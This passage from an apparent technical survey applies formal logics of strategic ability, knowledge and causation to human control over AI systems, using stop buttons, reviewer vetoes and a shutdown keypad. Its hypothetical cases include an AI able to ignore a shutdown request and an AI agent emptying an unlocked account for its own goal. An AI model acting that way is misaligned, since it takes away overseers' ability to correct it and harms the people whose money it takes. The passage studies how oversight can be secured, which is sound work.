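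Pauly also claimed that every playable effectivity function matches some game. Goranko, Jamroga and Turrini (2013), in *Strategic Games and Truly Playable Effectivity Functions*, found exceptions with infinitely many outcomes. In one, a single player can force the outcome into any infinite set of whole numbers, but not into any finite set. No game matches this function, because each strategy of a sole player leads to one particular number, which she can therefore enforce. The problem does not arise with finitely many outcomes, as in both running examples, and Pauly's axioms for the logic need no change.

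### Guarantees over time

Alternating-time temporal logic (ATL) can express changes in what agents can enforce, such as a reviewer losing the ability to stop an AI, because its statements are about whole courses of events. A *strategy* in ATL is a rule that gives an agent's next move for every possible sequence of states so far. The statement ⟨⟨C⟩⟩ψ, or "C can enforce ψ", is true in a state if there is a strategy for each member of C such that ψ holds on every course of events that can follow from that state when they all use their strategies.

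Here ψ can be a claim that something is true in the next state, is always true, is eventually true, or remains true until something else becomes true. Coalition logic corresponds to the part of ATL whose only temporal operator is "next", so [C]φ means the same as ⟨⟨C⟩⟩ next φ.

An example from Alur and colleagues is structured like many permission systems for AI agents. A train outside a railway crossing can ask a controller for permission to enter. The controller can grant the request, deny it or leave it waiting. A train with permission can enter the crossing or give the permission up. Once the train is inside, the controller decides when it leaves and the crossing reopens to new requests.

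To find where the controller can keep the train out for good, start with all the states in which it is outside, and repeatedly remove any state from which the controller can't make sure that the next state is still on the list:

- Away: the train can only stay away or make a request, so this state remains.
- Waiting: the controller can deny the request, so this state remains.
- Permitted: the train can enter whatever the controller does, so this state goes.

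Another round removes no more states, so the controller can keep the train out forever if the train is away or waiting, but not once the train has permission to enter. The controller can still force the train out one step after it enters, but this doesn't prevent harm that happens on entry. The controller can never make the train enter on its own, although the controller and the train can bring this about together.

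Alur and colleagues show that a computer can check any ATL statement in this way, in time proportional to the size of the game structure multiplied by the length of the statement. But the game structure can be enormous. A system with 20 yes-or-no variables can have about a million states.

ATL can also express the requirement that a human never loses the ability to stop an AI:

⟨⟨∅⟩⟩ always ⟨⟨human⟩⟩ next stopped

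The empty coalition ∅ can enforce only what happens no matter how everyone acts. The whole statement means that nothing anyone does, including the AI, can lead to a state where the human can't stop the AI at the next step. The railway crossing fails the corresponding test because the controller can't keep the train out once the train has permission to enter. An organisation that checks only whether the stop button works today has checked ⟨⟨human⟩⟩ next stopped, which is a much weaker condition.

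### Seeing the other's move first

In the lamp example, neither agent can enforce a result, yet either could produce whichever result it wanted if it saw the other's switch first. Game theorists distinguish these two kinds of power:

- C is *α-effective* for an outcome if it has one strategy that produces the outcome against every strategy of the others.
- C is *β-effective* for an outcome if, for every strategy of the others, it has some strategy that produces the outcome.

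An agent is α-effective for a result if it has a single strategy that guarantees the result whatever the others do. It is β-effective if, for each choice the others could make, it has some strategy that produces the result. Pauly (1999) based the logic in *Modeling Coalitional Power in Modal Logic* on α-effectivity, a notion from social choice theory, so "enforce" means α-effectivity here. In the lamp example, the human and the AI are each β-effective for both results but α-effective for neither.

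ATL can also express β-effectivity for a single step, since C is β-effective for an outcome exactly when the others cannot avoid it. Alur and colleagues point out that this doesn't imply that C can enforce the outcome. In their counterexample, two players have two moves each and a statement is true when the moves match, which is the lamp example with the lamp off.

They also show how to represent an agent that reacts to another's move within the same step. If the AI sees the human's switch before setting its own, it has four moves instead of two: set its switch to 0, set it to 1, copy the human, or do the opposite. Copying keeps the lamp off and doing the opposite keeps it lit, so the AI can now enforce either outcome. The same four combinations of switch positions are still possible, so a complete list of possible results would not show that the AI had gained full control.

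In the veto example, seeing the others' moves first doesn't change what anyone can bring about. If the AI withholds its proposal, the reviewers can't release the software however much they know. α- and β-effectivity are also equivalent when agents act strictly in turn and everyone sees the current state, because then either one side can enforce the outcome or the other side can prevent it. An agent can have the power to react without the information to use it well.

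### Seeing to it that

In coalition logic and ATL, a reviewer who stays silent has the same ability to stop a release as one who vetoes. STIT logic distinguishes the two reviewers. In its models, time branches like a tree, with a single past and several possible futures at each moment, and a *history* is one complete path through the tree. An agent acts by choosing among groups of histories, called its *choice cells*. The agent thereby rules out every history outside the chosen cell but doesn't decide which history inside it occurs.

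When the AI and three reviewers all decide at the same moment, there are 16 possible histories. A reviewer's choice divides them into eight with her veto and eight without it. The release stops in all eight with her veto. In the eight without it, the release goes out in one and stops in the other seven.

STIT also assumes *independence of agents*, meaning that any selection of one choice cell per agent has at least one history in common, so no agent can make another agent's choice impossible at the moment of choosing. The two operators competing for a seat would violate this assumption too.

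*Automating Agential Reasoning* (2019) uses three operators, written slightly differently here:

- □φ, "φ is settled": φ is true on every history that passes through the moment.
- [i stit]φ, the *Chellas* operator: φ is true on every history in the cell that agent i has chosen.
- [i dstit]φ, the *deliberative* operator: [i stit]φ is true and □φ is false.

The Chellas operator is named after the philosopher Brian Chellas, although *Alternative axiomatics and complexity of deliberative STIT theories* (2007) notes that his original version lacked independence of agents.

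Used alone, the Chellas operator attributes too much to agents. Suppose the AI acts first and withholds its proposal, so that no remaining history contains a release by the time a reviewer decides. Whether she vetoes or stays silent, she sees to it in the Chellas sense that nothing is released. She also sees to it that every necessary truth holds, such as that two and two make four. The deliberative operator excludes both cases, because it requires that the outcome might still have been otherwise at that moment. Chin and colleagues exclude foregone conclusions from their definition of control for much the same reason.

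This makes timing important. If the AI withholds its proposal at the same moment as a reviewer vetoes, the outcome is not yet settled, so each of them sees to the stop in the deliberative sense. If the AI withholds it a second earlier, only the AI sees to the stop, because the outcome is already settled when the reviewer vetoes.

The deliberative operator and counterfactual dependence can give almost opposite results. In the table, everyone chooses at the same moment.

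| What happened | Pivotal | Sees to the outcome alone |
|---|---|---|
| AI proposed, nobody vetoed, released | the AI and all three reviewers | nobody |
| AI proposed, one vetoed, stopped | the vetoing reviewer | the vetoing reviewer |
| AI proposed, all three vetoed, stopped | nobody | each reviewer |
| The lamp is lit | the human and the AI | neither |

An agent sees to an outcome if its choice was enough to guarantee that outcome. When several agents veto a proposal and any one veto would block it, each of them sees to its defeat under the deliberative STIT operator. Likewise, in Jiang and Naumov's clemency example, the board and the governor each see to the execution if both refuse clemency.

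When no one vetoes a release, though, the deliberative operator gives no individual any role in it. STIT can assign the release to all four parties as a group. In the philosopher John Horty's version, which *Ceteris Paribus Structure in Logics of Game Forms* (2013) uses, a group's choice consists of the histories that its members' chosen cells have in common. Here they have only one history in common, and the release goes out in it. But if three silent reviewers let a faulty release through, attributing it to the group is a poor account of how much control each had, and their ability to enforce a stop is more informative.

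STIT can also express that ability. Coalition logic's [C]φ becomes "it is possible that C sees to it that φ is true next", where "possible" means true on at least one history through the moment. When a reviewer stays silent, she doesn't see to a stop, but "it is possible that she sees to a stop" is still true. Goranko and colleagues note that several results of this type connect ATL and STIT to coalition logic. Strategies that span several moments need a richer version of STIT, since an ordinary choice cell belongs to a single moment. In the opposite direction, *Ceteris Paribus Structure in Logics of Game Forms* explores how to embed a version of STIT without time in a logic of games.

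### From causal models to strategies

*Causes and Strategies in Multiagent Systems* (Kerkhove, Alechina and Dastani, 2025) builds a game structure, which describes what agents are able to do, from a context and a structural causal model, which describes how agents would respond to a change. The construction first marks which variables are agents' choices and orders them so that each agent acts after any agent whose choice can affect its own. The game has one path for every combination of choices. Each choice is an intervention on the causal model, and the model's equations fix the remaining variables. A path on which the agents set A to a and B to b therefore ends in the state that the causal model gives under do(A = a, B = b).

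In their example, a human driver and a driving assistant jointly control a car, and the car hits an obstacle only if both keep driving. A detector signals to the assistant when there is an obstacle. In the given context, there is an obstacle and the driver is distracted, so she keeps driving. The detector sends its signal, the assistant brakes, and there is no collision. The game has 13 states: one at the start, four after the driver and the detector have acted, and eight after the assistant has acted.

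Each agent's equation in the causal model becomes a strategy of doing what the equation prescribes given the choices already made. An agent's choice is a *but-for cause* of an outcome if the outcome counterfactually depends on it. Kerkhove and colleagues prove that this holds if and only if the agent had a strategy that would have prevented the outcome *provided the other agents followed the causal model*. If the detector had stayed silent, the assistant would have driven on and the car would have crashed, so the detector's signal was a but-for cause of the car not crashing.

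For groups, the result also requires that no smaller part of the group has such a strategy, a condition their proof overlooks. The assistant and the driver could together have produced a collision by both driving on. But the driver was driving on anyway, so the assistant's braking was a cause by itself, and under Halpern's definition the pair's choices together were not a cause.

The proviso about the other agents separates causing from enforcing. The detector can't enforce a collision or its absence, because whatever signal the assistant received, it could brake or drive on. Conversely, the driver could have enforced safety by braking, but her choice was not a cause of the absence of a collision, since the assistant would have prevented one either way.

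In the veto example, a reviewer who casts the only veto has a strategy for getting the software released, given that the AI proposed it and her colleagues stayed silent, but she cannot enforce the release. If all three reviewers veto, no single reviewer has a strategy for a release, even when the others act as the model specifies, but the three together have one.

The same distinction applies to obedience as Carey and Everitt define it. If an AI system is obedient, the human has a strategy for shutting it down as long as it follows its current policy. But she can't enforce a shutdown if the system is able to ignore her, even if it never would. To enforce one, she needs a method that works whatever the system does, such as cutting its power.

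Kerkhove and colleagues extend the result to Halpern's modified definition of a cause. Applying it requires already knowing which variables to freeze, so it is less useful for discovering causes. Each game also covers only one context, and the causal model must be deterministic and free of feedback loops. Kerkhove and colleagues suggest that future work could use the translation to compare cause-based definitions of responsibility with strategy-based ones.

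### Whether a guarantee is too much to ask

One objection to defining control as enforcement is that people can rarely guarantee an outcome. If the software fails to register one veto in a million, no reviewer can enforce a stop. If an engineer could disable the stop button and the model includes him as an agent, nobody can enforce a shutdown without his help, even if he would never disable it. Enforcement also has no degrees, so under this definition a button that works 99.9% of the time gives its user no more control than one that never works.

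One way to relax the requirement is to exclude some of the others' behaviour. At the railway crossing, the train can't enforce its entry because the controller might refuse forever. Alur and colleagues add *fairness constraints*, which exclude courses of events in which an agent neglects some move indefinitely. If a controller who receives infinitely many requests must grant infinitely many of them, the train can enforce entry by continuing to ask. A weaker constraint that requires a grant only when a request stays open indefinitely isn't enough, since the controller can deny each request and wait for the next. The guarantee is then only as well supported as the constraint, which is a serious weakness if the constraint concerns how an AI system will behave.

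Another remedy is to add probabilities. Probabilistic versions of ATL, such as the one that Mu and Najib extend to define responsibility, contain statements of the form

⟨C⟩P≥p[ψ]

This is true if C has a strategy that makes the probability of ψ at least p, whatever strategies the others use. Strategies can now be random. The highest such p measures how far C can guarantee ψ. If vetoes always work, the highest p for a reviewer stopping a release is 1. If each veto fails 1% of the time, it is 0.99 for a sole reviewer and 0.999999 for three reviewers whose vetoes fail independently.

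The table gives the highest probability that each party can guarantee. The lottery is the earlier one with three tickets for the human and seven for the AI.

| Outcome | Human alone | AI alone | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release, decided by lottery | 0.3 | 0.7 | 1 |
| Lamp lit, switches set at the same time | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Lamp lit, AI sees the human's switch first | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Release, with one reviewer | 0 | 0 | 1 |
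| Stop, with one reviewer | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In the lamp example, the human guarantees a probability of 0.5 by flipping a coin to set her switch, because the AI then can't make the two switches more likely to match. In the lottery example, the figures equal the 30% and 70% shares without any rule for dividing the outcome. But the figures aren't shares in general, because the rows for one reviewer add up to 0 and 2 rather than 1.

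An agent can guarantee a probability without influencing the outcome. If a coin flip alone controls the lamp, the human can "guarantee" that it is lit with probability 0.5 by doing nothing. Following the idea behind the deliberative operator, we can correct for this by subtracting the probability that is guaranteed however everyone acts. This leaves 0 for the lamp controlled by a coin and 0.5 for the lamp with two switches.

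*Modal Extensions of Łukasiewicz Logic for Modeling Coalitional Power* (2014) introduces degrees differently, using a logic in which statements can be partly true. That would suit outcomes that are a matter of degree, such as whether a release is well documented. It is less suitable for a stop button that occasionally fails, because the system either stops or doesn't.

Probabilistic guarantees lack several advantages of strict ones. They weaken with repetition. A reviewer who can stop each bad release with probability 0.99 has only about a 37% chance of stopping all of a hundred, if the failures are independent. They also weaken when combined. If one agent can guarantee X with probability 0.9 and another can guarantee Y with probability 0.9, together they can be sure only of a probability of at least 0.8 that both happen. If both probabilities are 0.5, this lower limit falls to 0. Superadditivity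 in its original form and the exclusivity that follows from it therefore hold only for certainties. In the lamp example, the human can guarantee a probability of 0.5 that the lamp is lit while the AI guarantees a probability of 0.5 that it is off.

Someone also has to estimate how often vetoes fail or brakes slip, which strict enforcement doesn't require. Checking the statements is harder too. Mu and Najib show that checking their version is in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a manageable amount of memory but that may take a very long time. They also restrict agents to strategies that depend only on the current state.

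Under either remedy, a guarantee must still hold against the least cooperative behaviour the model allows. This standard seems right for stopping an AI system, because people are most likely to need the stop button when the system behaves in a way nobody expected, and its past cooperation is then weak evidence that the button will work. The standard is too demanding for outcomes that a human needs the AI's help to achieve. Even if the AI has carried out her every request for a year, she still can't enforce a release, just as a manager can't enforce one when a reliable employee is free to refuse. For such outcomes, it is more informative to ask what she can bring about if the AI follows its usual policy.

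## Knowing how to act as a condition on control

Suppose an AI system stops if someone types the right six-digit code into a keypad. Only one of the million possible codes works, and a single wrong entry locks the keypad. The human at the keypad doesn't know the code. She types 314159, but the right code is 271828, so the system keeps running.

She had a great deal of control by several of the definitions so far. The system would have stopped if she had typed 271828, so the outcome counterfactually depended on her choice, and her degree of responsibility for it is 1. She could also enforce a stop, because typing 271828 is a strategy that guarantees one whatever the AI does. In ATL, the statement ⟨⟨human⟩⟩ next stopped is true.

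But she had no way to tell which of the million strategies would work. Her chance of stopping the system was one in a million, and Chin and colleagues' lottery example shows why a lucky win isn't control. The lamp poses the same problem on a smaller scale. If the human can't see how the AI has set its switch, she is in effect guessing between two keypad codes.

### Uniform strategies

ATL gives this result because its strategies can depend on facts that the agent can't observe. *Constructive Knowledge* (Jamroga and Ågotnes, 2007) illustrates the problem with a banker who sets the code of a safe and a robber who doesn't know it. If the robber types the wrong code, the vault door closes and traps him. In ATL, he has a strategy for opening the safe even before the banker has chosen a code. The strategy is to type 00000 if the code is 00000, 00001 if the code is 00001, and so on, but he can't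 follow it without knowing the code.

A *uniform strategy* prescribes the same action in all situations that the agent can't tell apart. If q ~ q′ means that the agent can't distinguish situation q from situation q′, a strategy s is uniform when

s(q) = s(q′) whenever q ~ q′

A group's strategy is uniform if each member's part of it is. Requiring uniformity excludes the robber's rule, but it doesn't solve the whole problem. Suppose the banker sets the code to 23087 and goes to lunch. "Type 23087, whatever the code is" is uniform because it prescribes the same action everywhere, and it opens the safe. A minute earlier, the robber had no uniform strategy that would open the safe. He acquired one just by waiting, although he has learned nothing about the code. "Type 271828" is likewise a uniform strategy for the human at the keypad.

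### Knowing that a strategy exists and knowing which one works

Jamroga and Ågotnes therefore distinguish four levels of ability. At the keypad they are, from weakest to strongest:

- The human may happen to stop the system, but no uniform strategy guarantees it. This is her position before anyone has set the code.
- Some uniform strategy would stop the system, but she may not know this. She might suspect that the keypad is disconnected when it isn't.
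- She knows that some uniform strategy would stop the system, but not which one. Philosophers call this knowledge *de dicto*.
- She knows of a particular strategy that it would stop the system. This is knowledge *de re*.

Only *de re* knowledge gives her control over whether the system stops. It requires a single strategy that works for every code that might be right. With *de dicto* knowledge, there is a strategy that works for each of those codes, but it may differ from code to code.

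In epistemic logic, the logic of knowledge, the usual operator K means that an agent knows a statement if it is true in each situation she can't rule out. The statement that the human knows she can stop the system is then true even if a different strategy succeeds in each situation. Jamroga and Ågotnes add an operator for *constructive knowledge*, which requires a single strategy that succeeds in all these situations. The name comes from constructivism in mathematics, which holds that proving an object exists requires finding or constructing it.

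*Together We Know How to Achieve* (Naumov and Tao, 2017) uses separate operators for having a strategy (S), knowing something (K) and knowing how to achieve something (H). In its example, a traveller reaches a fork where a sign says that one road leads to prosperity and the other to death, but not which is which. She has a strategy for reaching prosperity (p) and knows that she has one, but she doesn't know how to get there, so Sp and KSp are true and Hp is false.

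Knowing how to reach an outcome doesn't require knowing everything about the situation. In a variation on the example, the traveller can't tell which of two places she is in, but going left leads to prosperity from both, so she knows how to reach it. A designer can therefore give people control over an AI system either by informing them better or by making one action work in every situation. A button that stops the system whatever it is doing requires much less knowledge to use than a keypad.

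The know-how operator needs one correction before it can define control. Under Naumov and Tao's axioms, anyone who knows that an outcome is unavoidable also knows how to achieve it. For example, someone who knows that the system will shut down at midnight whatever they do would count as knowing how to shut it down by then. The deliberative STIT operator avoids this problem by requiring that the outcome isn't already settled, and adding the same requirement to the know-how operator fixes it.

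STIT itself doesn't distinguish a lucky guess from an informed choice. If the human types 271828 at random, her choice still guarantees that the system stops, so she sees to the stop in the deliberative sense. *Epistemic STIT* adds knowledge operators to express that an agent *knowingly* sees to something. This requires her action to guarantee the outcome in every situation she couldn't rule out when she acted. The lucky guesser doesn't meet this requirement, because the same six digits would have locked the keypad in nearly all of those situations.

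Epistemic STIT also distinguishes two claims about her ability. "She knows that it is possible for her to see to a stop" is true, but "it is possible for her to knowingly see to a stop" is false. To express the second claim, the model has to specify which choices in different situations count as typing the same code. The timing of her knowledge also matters, because after a lucky guess she can infer from the system's stopping that her code was right, but too late for this to have guided her. *Counterfactual and Seeing-to-it Responsibilities in Strategic Games* (Naumov and Tao, 2023) combines a seeing-to-it operator with *ex ante* knowledge, which is what an agent knows before acting.

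### Groups that know how when no member does

Suppose a security officer knows the first three digits of the code and an engineer knows the last three. Each still has a thousand possible codes to choose from, but together they have all six digits. A group's *distributed knowledge* is what its members would know if they pooled all their information. Naumov and Tao's H operator uses distributed knowledge for groups, so the officer and the engineer together know how to stop the system, although neither does alone.

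Groups with equal power can differ in know-how. In one of Naumov and Tao's examples, three agents vote left or right and the majority decides, so any two of them can determine the result. The first and second agents know that they can reach their goal but don't know how, because neither can distinguish two situations that require opposite votes. The second and third agents do know how, because the two situations that neither of them can distinguish require the same vote.

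*Distributed Knowing How* (Liu and Wang, 2025) extends the idea to plans with several steps. For example, if one mathematician can prove a lemma and another can prove a theorem from that lemma, together they know how to prove the theorem. In another example, two doctors have each diagnosed one of a patient's two illnesses. The right treatment for each illness depends on whether the patient also has the other, and only the other doctor knows that. Neither doctor knows how to cure even the illness she has diagnosed, but together they know how to cure both. Liu and Wang assume that nobody outside a group can affect the results of its actions, which is reasonable for proving theorems but not for stopping an AI system that might change the code.

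The people who act don't have to be the ones who know what to do. Jamroga and Ågotnes describe a company that can't tell what state its market is in and hires two experts. One can recognise an oligopoly and the other a bad economy. When the market favours small firms, neither expert can identify the right strategy alone, but they can work it out together and the company can carry it out.

Pooled knowledge is useful only if people can share it. Suppose the officer and the engineer sit at separate terminals and can't communicate. The officer knows only the first three digits but has to enter the last three, while the engineer knows only the last three but has to enter the first three. Each must guess, so their chance of success is 1/1,000 × 1/1,000, the same as a stranger's.

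People who have to coordinate without talking may need *common knowledge* of a strategy, which means that everyone knows it works, everyone knows that everyone knows this, and so on without end. This can be impossible. Farestam and Gurov (2025), in *Unattainability of Common Knowledge in Asymmetric Games with Imperfect Information*, study a game in which one agent can act but has no information about the state of the game, and the other sees the whole state but can neither act nor observe the first agent's actions. They show that these two agents can never have common knowledge of the current state. An overseer who watches an AI system's internal state and an operator who can only press buttons would be in a similar position if they could not communicate.

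### What imperfect information costs

When agents see everything, a computer can check state by state what they can enforce, as in the railway crossing example. This works because an agent can stay safe forever if it is safe now and can always move to a state from which it can stay safe. That principle fails for uniform strategies. Before the banker sets the code, the robber is safe, and whichever code the banker chooses, some uniform strategy will then keep the robber out of jail. But no single uniform strategy keeps him out from the start, because he would have to type the same number whatever the code was.

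The computer therefore has to consider whole strategies, and there can be many of them. An agent that can distinguish 30 situations and has two actions in each has 2³⁰ uniform strategies, or just over a billion. Jamroga and Ågotnes report that checking ATL statements with uniform strategies is Δ₂ᴾ-complete. Δ₂ᴾ is the class of problems that a computer can solve quickly if it can repeatedly call a solver for NP problems. With perfect information, the problem is PTIME-complete, so a computer can solve it quickly without that solver. Adding constructive knowledge doesn't raise the complexity above Δ₂ᴾ.

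These results apply to agents whose strategies depend only on the current situation. Jamroga and Ågotnes note that if agents can also remember everything that has happened, researchers believe the problem is undecidable, which would mean that no algorithm can solve it in every case. Software can still help with particular systems. *STV* (Kurpiewski, Jamroga and Knapik, 2019) presents an experimental tool with several algorithms for reducing the difficulty.

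### Strategic responsibility

In *Strategic Responsibility Under Imperfect Information*, Yazdanpanah, Dastani and colleagues (2019) use uniform strategies to assign responsibility after an event. Under their definition, a group is responsible for an outcome if, at some earlier point, it had a uniform strategy for avoiding that outcome and no smaller part of the group did. This resembles the strategic backward responsibility of Baier and colleagues.

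In their main example, four community leaders called North, East, West and South visit a king. North has a pill with 1 gram of poison and East has one with 3 grams. West has a pill with 3 grams of antidote and South has one with 5. Each gram of antidote cancels a gram of poison, but 4 leftover grams of either will kill. North and East have access to the king's wine first, then West and South, and nobody sees what the others do. All four drop their pills into the wine, which then contains 4 grams of poison and 8 of antidote. The king dies of the remaining 4 grams of antidote.

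No leader alone could have guaranteed the king's survival. West and South could have done so together if West had dropped in his pill and South had kept his. At most 3 grams of either substance would then have been left over, whatever North and East had done. West and South therefore knew how to save the king without knowing what was in the cup. South could also have saved him with North or with East, and so could North, East and West together. Yazdanpanah and colleagues divide the responsibility using the Shapley value, which gives South 1/2 and each of the others 1/6. North and East get equal shares although North's pill was a third the size of East's.

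Yazdanpanah and colleagues want to hold people responsible only for what they could have prevented given their knowledge, but their definition doesn't always do this. It tests a strategy only from the situation the group was actually in, not from the others the group couldn't rule out. At the keypad, "type 271828" passes the test, so the definition makes the human fully responsible for the system's continuing to run. Requiring constructive knowledge of the strategy would correct this. *Blameworthiness in Strategic Games* (Naumov and Tao, 2019) has no knowledge condition. It counts a coalition as blamable whenever the coalition had a strategy to prevent what happened, so the human at the keypad is blamable too.

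### Causation with an epistemic condition

In his paper on moral responsibility for AI systems, Beckers holds an agent responsible for an outcome if it had control over its action, the action caused the outcome, and the agent believed that it could have avoided being responsible by acting differently. He counts any action that results from the correct operation of an AI system's program as under the system's control. This is control over the action, not its outcome, and the human at the keypad also has it because she decides what to type.

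Beckers compares his definition with one from Braham and van Hees and one he bases on Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's work. All three require that the agent believed an alternative action would have lowered some probability, but they differ in which probability.

| Definition | Kind of cause | What the agent believed it could have lowered |
|---|---|---|
| Braham and van Hees | Direct NESS | The probability of causing the outcome |
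| Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner | Halpern's modified definition | The probability of the outcome |
| Beckers | Counterfactual NESS | The probability of the outcome or, if that would stay the same, the probability of causing it |

Beckers calls an action a *counterfactual NESS* cause of an outcome if the action led to the outcome through a chain of direct NESS causes, and some alternative action would not have led to the outcome through the same chain or any part of it.

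Two of his examples show why he combines the two probabilities. In the first, a bomb explodes if either of two switches is on. An assassin believes his colleague has a 60% chance of turning on the first switch, and he turns on the second, which raises the probability of an explosion from 0.6 to 1. If his switch causes the explosion, he is clearly responsible. But the bomb is wired so that leaving his switch off would have helped to activate a detonator if his colleague had turned hers on. By his estimate, turning his switch on had a 0.4 probability of causing the explosion, and leaving it off had a 0.6 probability. Braham and van Hees's condition therefore excuses him.

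The second example is a firing squad of ten, each of whom is certain that the others will shoot. None of them can change the probability of death, so none is responsible under Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's condition. Beckers holds them responsible because each could have avoided being a cause of the death without making the death more likely.

At the keypad, typing 314159 caused the system to keep running under all three definitions. But every other code seemed equally likely to fail, so the human isn't responsible under any of them. If she had typed nothing, she would have been responsible, because that would have raised the probability that the system kept running from 0.999999 to 1. Beckers's *degree of responsibility* adds the avoidable increase in the probability of the outcome to a weighted increase in the probability of causing it. Both increases would have been one in a million, so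 her degree would have been tiny, which describes her position much better than a degree of 1.

### How much knowledge is enough

Her empowerment at the keypad depends on how the calculation treats the code. If the code is fixed at 271828, typing it stops the system and typing anything else doesn't. Her action determines which of these two results occurs, so her empowerment is log₂ 2 = 1 bit. If the calculation averages over all the codes that might be right, each code she could type has the same one-in-a-million chance of working. What she types then carries no information about whether the system stops, so her empowerment is 0.

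The value is 1 bit if the best way to act is chosen separately for each possible code. It is 0 if the same way to act must be used for every code, as constructive knowledge requires. Averaging over the codes is therefore the right way to measure her control, whereas fixing the code shows what someone who knew it could do.

Averaging also allows for partial knowledge. The table assumes that she has one attempt, must type a code, and considers all the remaining codes equally likely.

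| Codes she can't rule out | Best chance of stopping the system | Empowerment (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 0.000001 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.0005 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.055 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.322 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

Know-how logics treat every row but the last as a failure. That is a reasonable standard for an emergency stop, but it has the same weakness as strict enforcement. Someone who is 99.9% sure of the code counts as not knowing how to stop the system, just like someone who has no idea. Adding probabilities makes the condition less strict. *Reasoning About Responsibility for Taking Risks* (Gladyshev, Alechina and colleagues, 2026) combines probability, strategic power, time and knowledge in a single logic and provides an efficient procedure for checking its statements.

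How much she needs to know also depends on the equipment. If the keypad allows ten attempts and she has narrowed the code down to ten possibilities, she knows how to stop the system, because she can try each in turn. But if the system could do serious harm while she tries them, she may need to know the exact code.

### False beliefs about the AI

In Naumov and Tao's logic, whatever an agent knows is true, so someone who is wrongly certain that the code is 314159 doesn't know how to stop the system. Under one of the logic's axioms, an agent that doesn't know how to achieve something always knows that it doesn't. This is unrealistic for people who oversee AI systems. An operator may be sure that typing "stop" will halt an AI agent when the command only halts the current task, and discover her mistake only when she needs the command to work.

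Whether a false belief removes control depends on what the belief is about. The operator is wrong about what her action does, so she has no control over whether the agent halts. If she instead knew the right command but wrongly believed the agent was harmless, she could still stop it whenever she chose, so she would have control but see no reason to use it. Carey and Everitt's vigilance condition deals with this second kind of mistake.

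A harder case is someone who knows the code but wrongly believes the keypad is disconnected. Typing the code would work, but in an emergency she would probably waste time looking for another way to stop the system. She seems to lack control until someone corrects her, even though she needs no further information about the code.

False beliefs can also produce blame without control. In an example that Yazdanpanah and colleagues discuss, one enemy poisons a traveller's water, and another enemy then empties the canteen, so the traveller dies of thirst in the desert. If the first enemy is certain that the poison killed the traveller, that enemy's degree of blame in Chockler and Halpern's sense is 1, although the poison had no effect. Yazdanpanah and colleagues give each enemy a share of 1/2 regardless of what they believe, because only the two together could have guaranteed the traveller's survival.

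Beckers requires the agent's action to be an actual cause, so a false belief isn't enough to make anyone responsible. He imagines an assassin who mistakes his gun for a flare gun and thinks firing it would warn the victim. The assassin doesn't fire, and a second assassin shoots the victim dead. The first assassin believes he could have made the death less likely, but his failure to fire didn't cause it.

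### Ignorance that someone could have avoided

Suppose the code is in a sealed envelope beside the keypad. The human knows this but doesn't open it, and when the system malfunctions she has only a few seconds to act. At that point, she doesn't know how to stop the system. Earlier, however, she had a uniform strategy of opening the envelope and typing the code inside, which would have worked whatever the code was. She therefore had control for as long as there was time to do both.

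This depends on her remembering what she read. Naumov and Tao assume that agents retain only what their current state records. A person can therefore know how to reach a situation in which a strategy exists without knowing how to reach one in which she knows what to do. For example, she might read the code during training but forget it before the emergency.

The envelope also changes who is responsible. Under Yazdanpanah and colleagues' definition, which covers every earlier point in the actual course of events, she is responsible for not having opened the envelope in time. Under Beckers's definition, she is not responsible for typing the wrong code, but one can also apply the definition to her earlier decision to leave the envelope sealed. By her own estimate, the probability that she would fail to stop the system was 0 if she opened the envelope and 0.999999 if she left it sealed.

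If she never knew about the envelope, neither the know-how logics nor Beckers's definition counts against her, because both depend on what she actually knew or believed. Her employer might reply that she should have read the manual. Chockler and Halpern's degree of blame allows the employer to judge her by the beliefs she ought to have had.

That is a sensible way to decide whether to excuse her, but not to measure her control. An operator who never learned the code can't stop the system, however much she is to blame for not learning it. An organisation that wants to know whether its staff can stop an AI system should therefore test what they know in an unannounced drill, rather than rely on what their training was supposed to teach them.

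## Control exercised through another agent's decisions

People who use AI agents often don't produce the outcome themselves. A human gives an instruction, the AI decides how to act on it, and the outcome follows. Suppose a manager tells an AI agent to pay an invoice (H = 1), the agent makes the payment (A = 1), and the supplier receives the money (O = 1). If the agent does what she asks, the equations are

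A = H and O = A

If the manager doesn't give the instruction (do(H = 0)), the AI agent makes no payment, and if the agent doesn't pay (do(A = 0)), the supplier receives nothing. The manager and the agent are therefore both pivotal, and each has a degree of responsibility of 1. The same is true if the agent tells the manager to pay and she does, because the equations have the same form.

The equations also describe a case in which the manager gives no instruction. Suppose she leaves a bank account unlocked (H = 1), and an AI agent pursuing its own goal empties it (A = 1). The agent would not have done this if she had locked the account. The loss depends on her carelessness in the same way that the payment depended on her instruction, so counterfactual dependence doesn't distinguish between instructing an agent to act and giving it the opportunity.

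A model that gives the manager more than two options can show the difference. If there are eight possible payees and the agent pays whichever one she names, she selects one of eight outcomes, which is 3 bits. If she instead locks or unlocks the account, she determines whether the money is paid but not to whom, which is at most 1 bit. Giving a vague instruction such as "make some money" is like unlocking the account, because the agent decides nearly everything.

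### Free and informed interventions

Lawyers have long had to decide when someone remains responsible for what another person did next. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law*, Anglo-American law usually requires that the defendant's act pass the "but for" test. The act must also be a *proximate* cause of the harm, which excludes causes that are too remote or accidental. Another person's later act can break the causal chain between the defendant's act and the harm, in which case it is called a *novus actus interveniens* ("new intervening act").

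The legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré gave the best-known account of when this happens. According to *Novus Actus and Beyond* (2021), under their formula the first person is normally relieved of criminal responsibility if a second person's intervention is "free, deliberate, and informed". The second person must also intend to exploit the situation and not be acting in concert with the first.

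This formula treats ordering a crime differently from creating an opportunity for one. If the manager leaves the account unlocked and a thief empties it, the thief's free choice relieves her of responsibility for the theft. If she tells an accomplice to empty it, the accomplice's choice doesn't relieve her of responsibility, because they are acting in concert. The legal scholar Glanville Williams thought that even then only the accomplice causes the theft, so the law can hold the manager responsible only through its separate rules on aiding and encouraging crimes.

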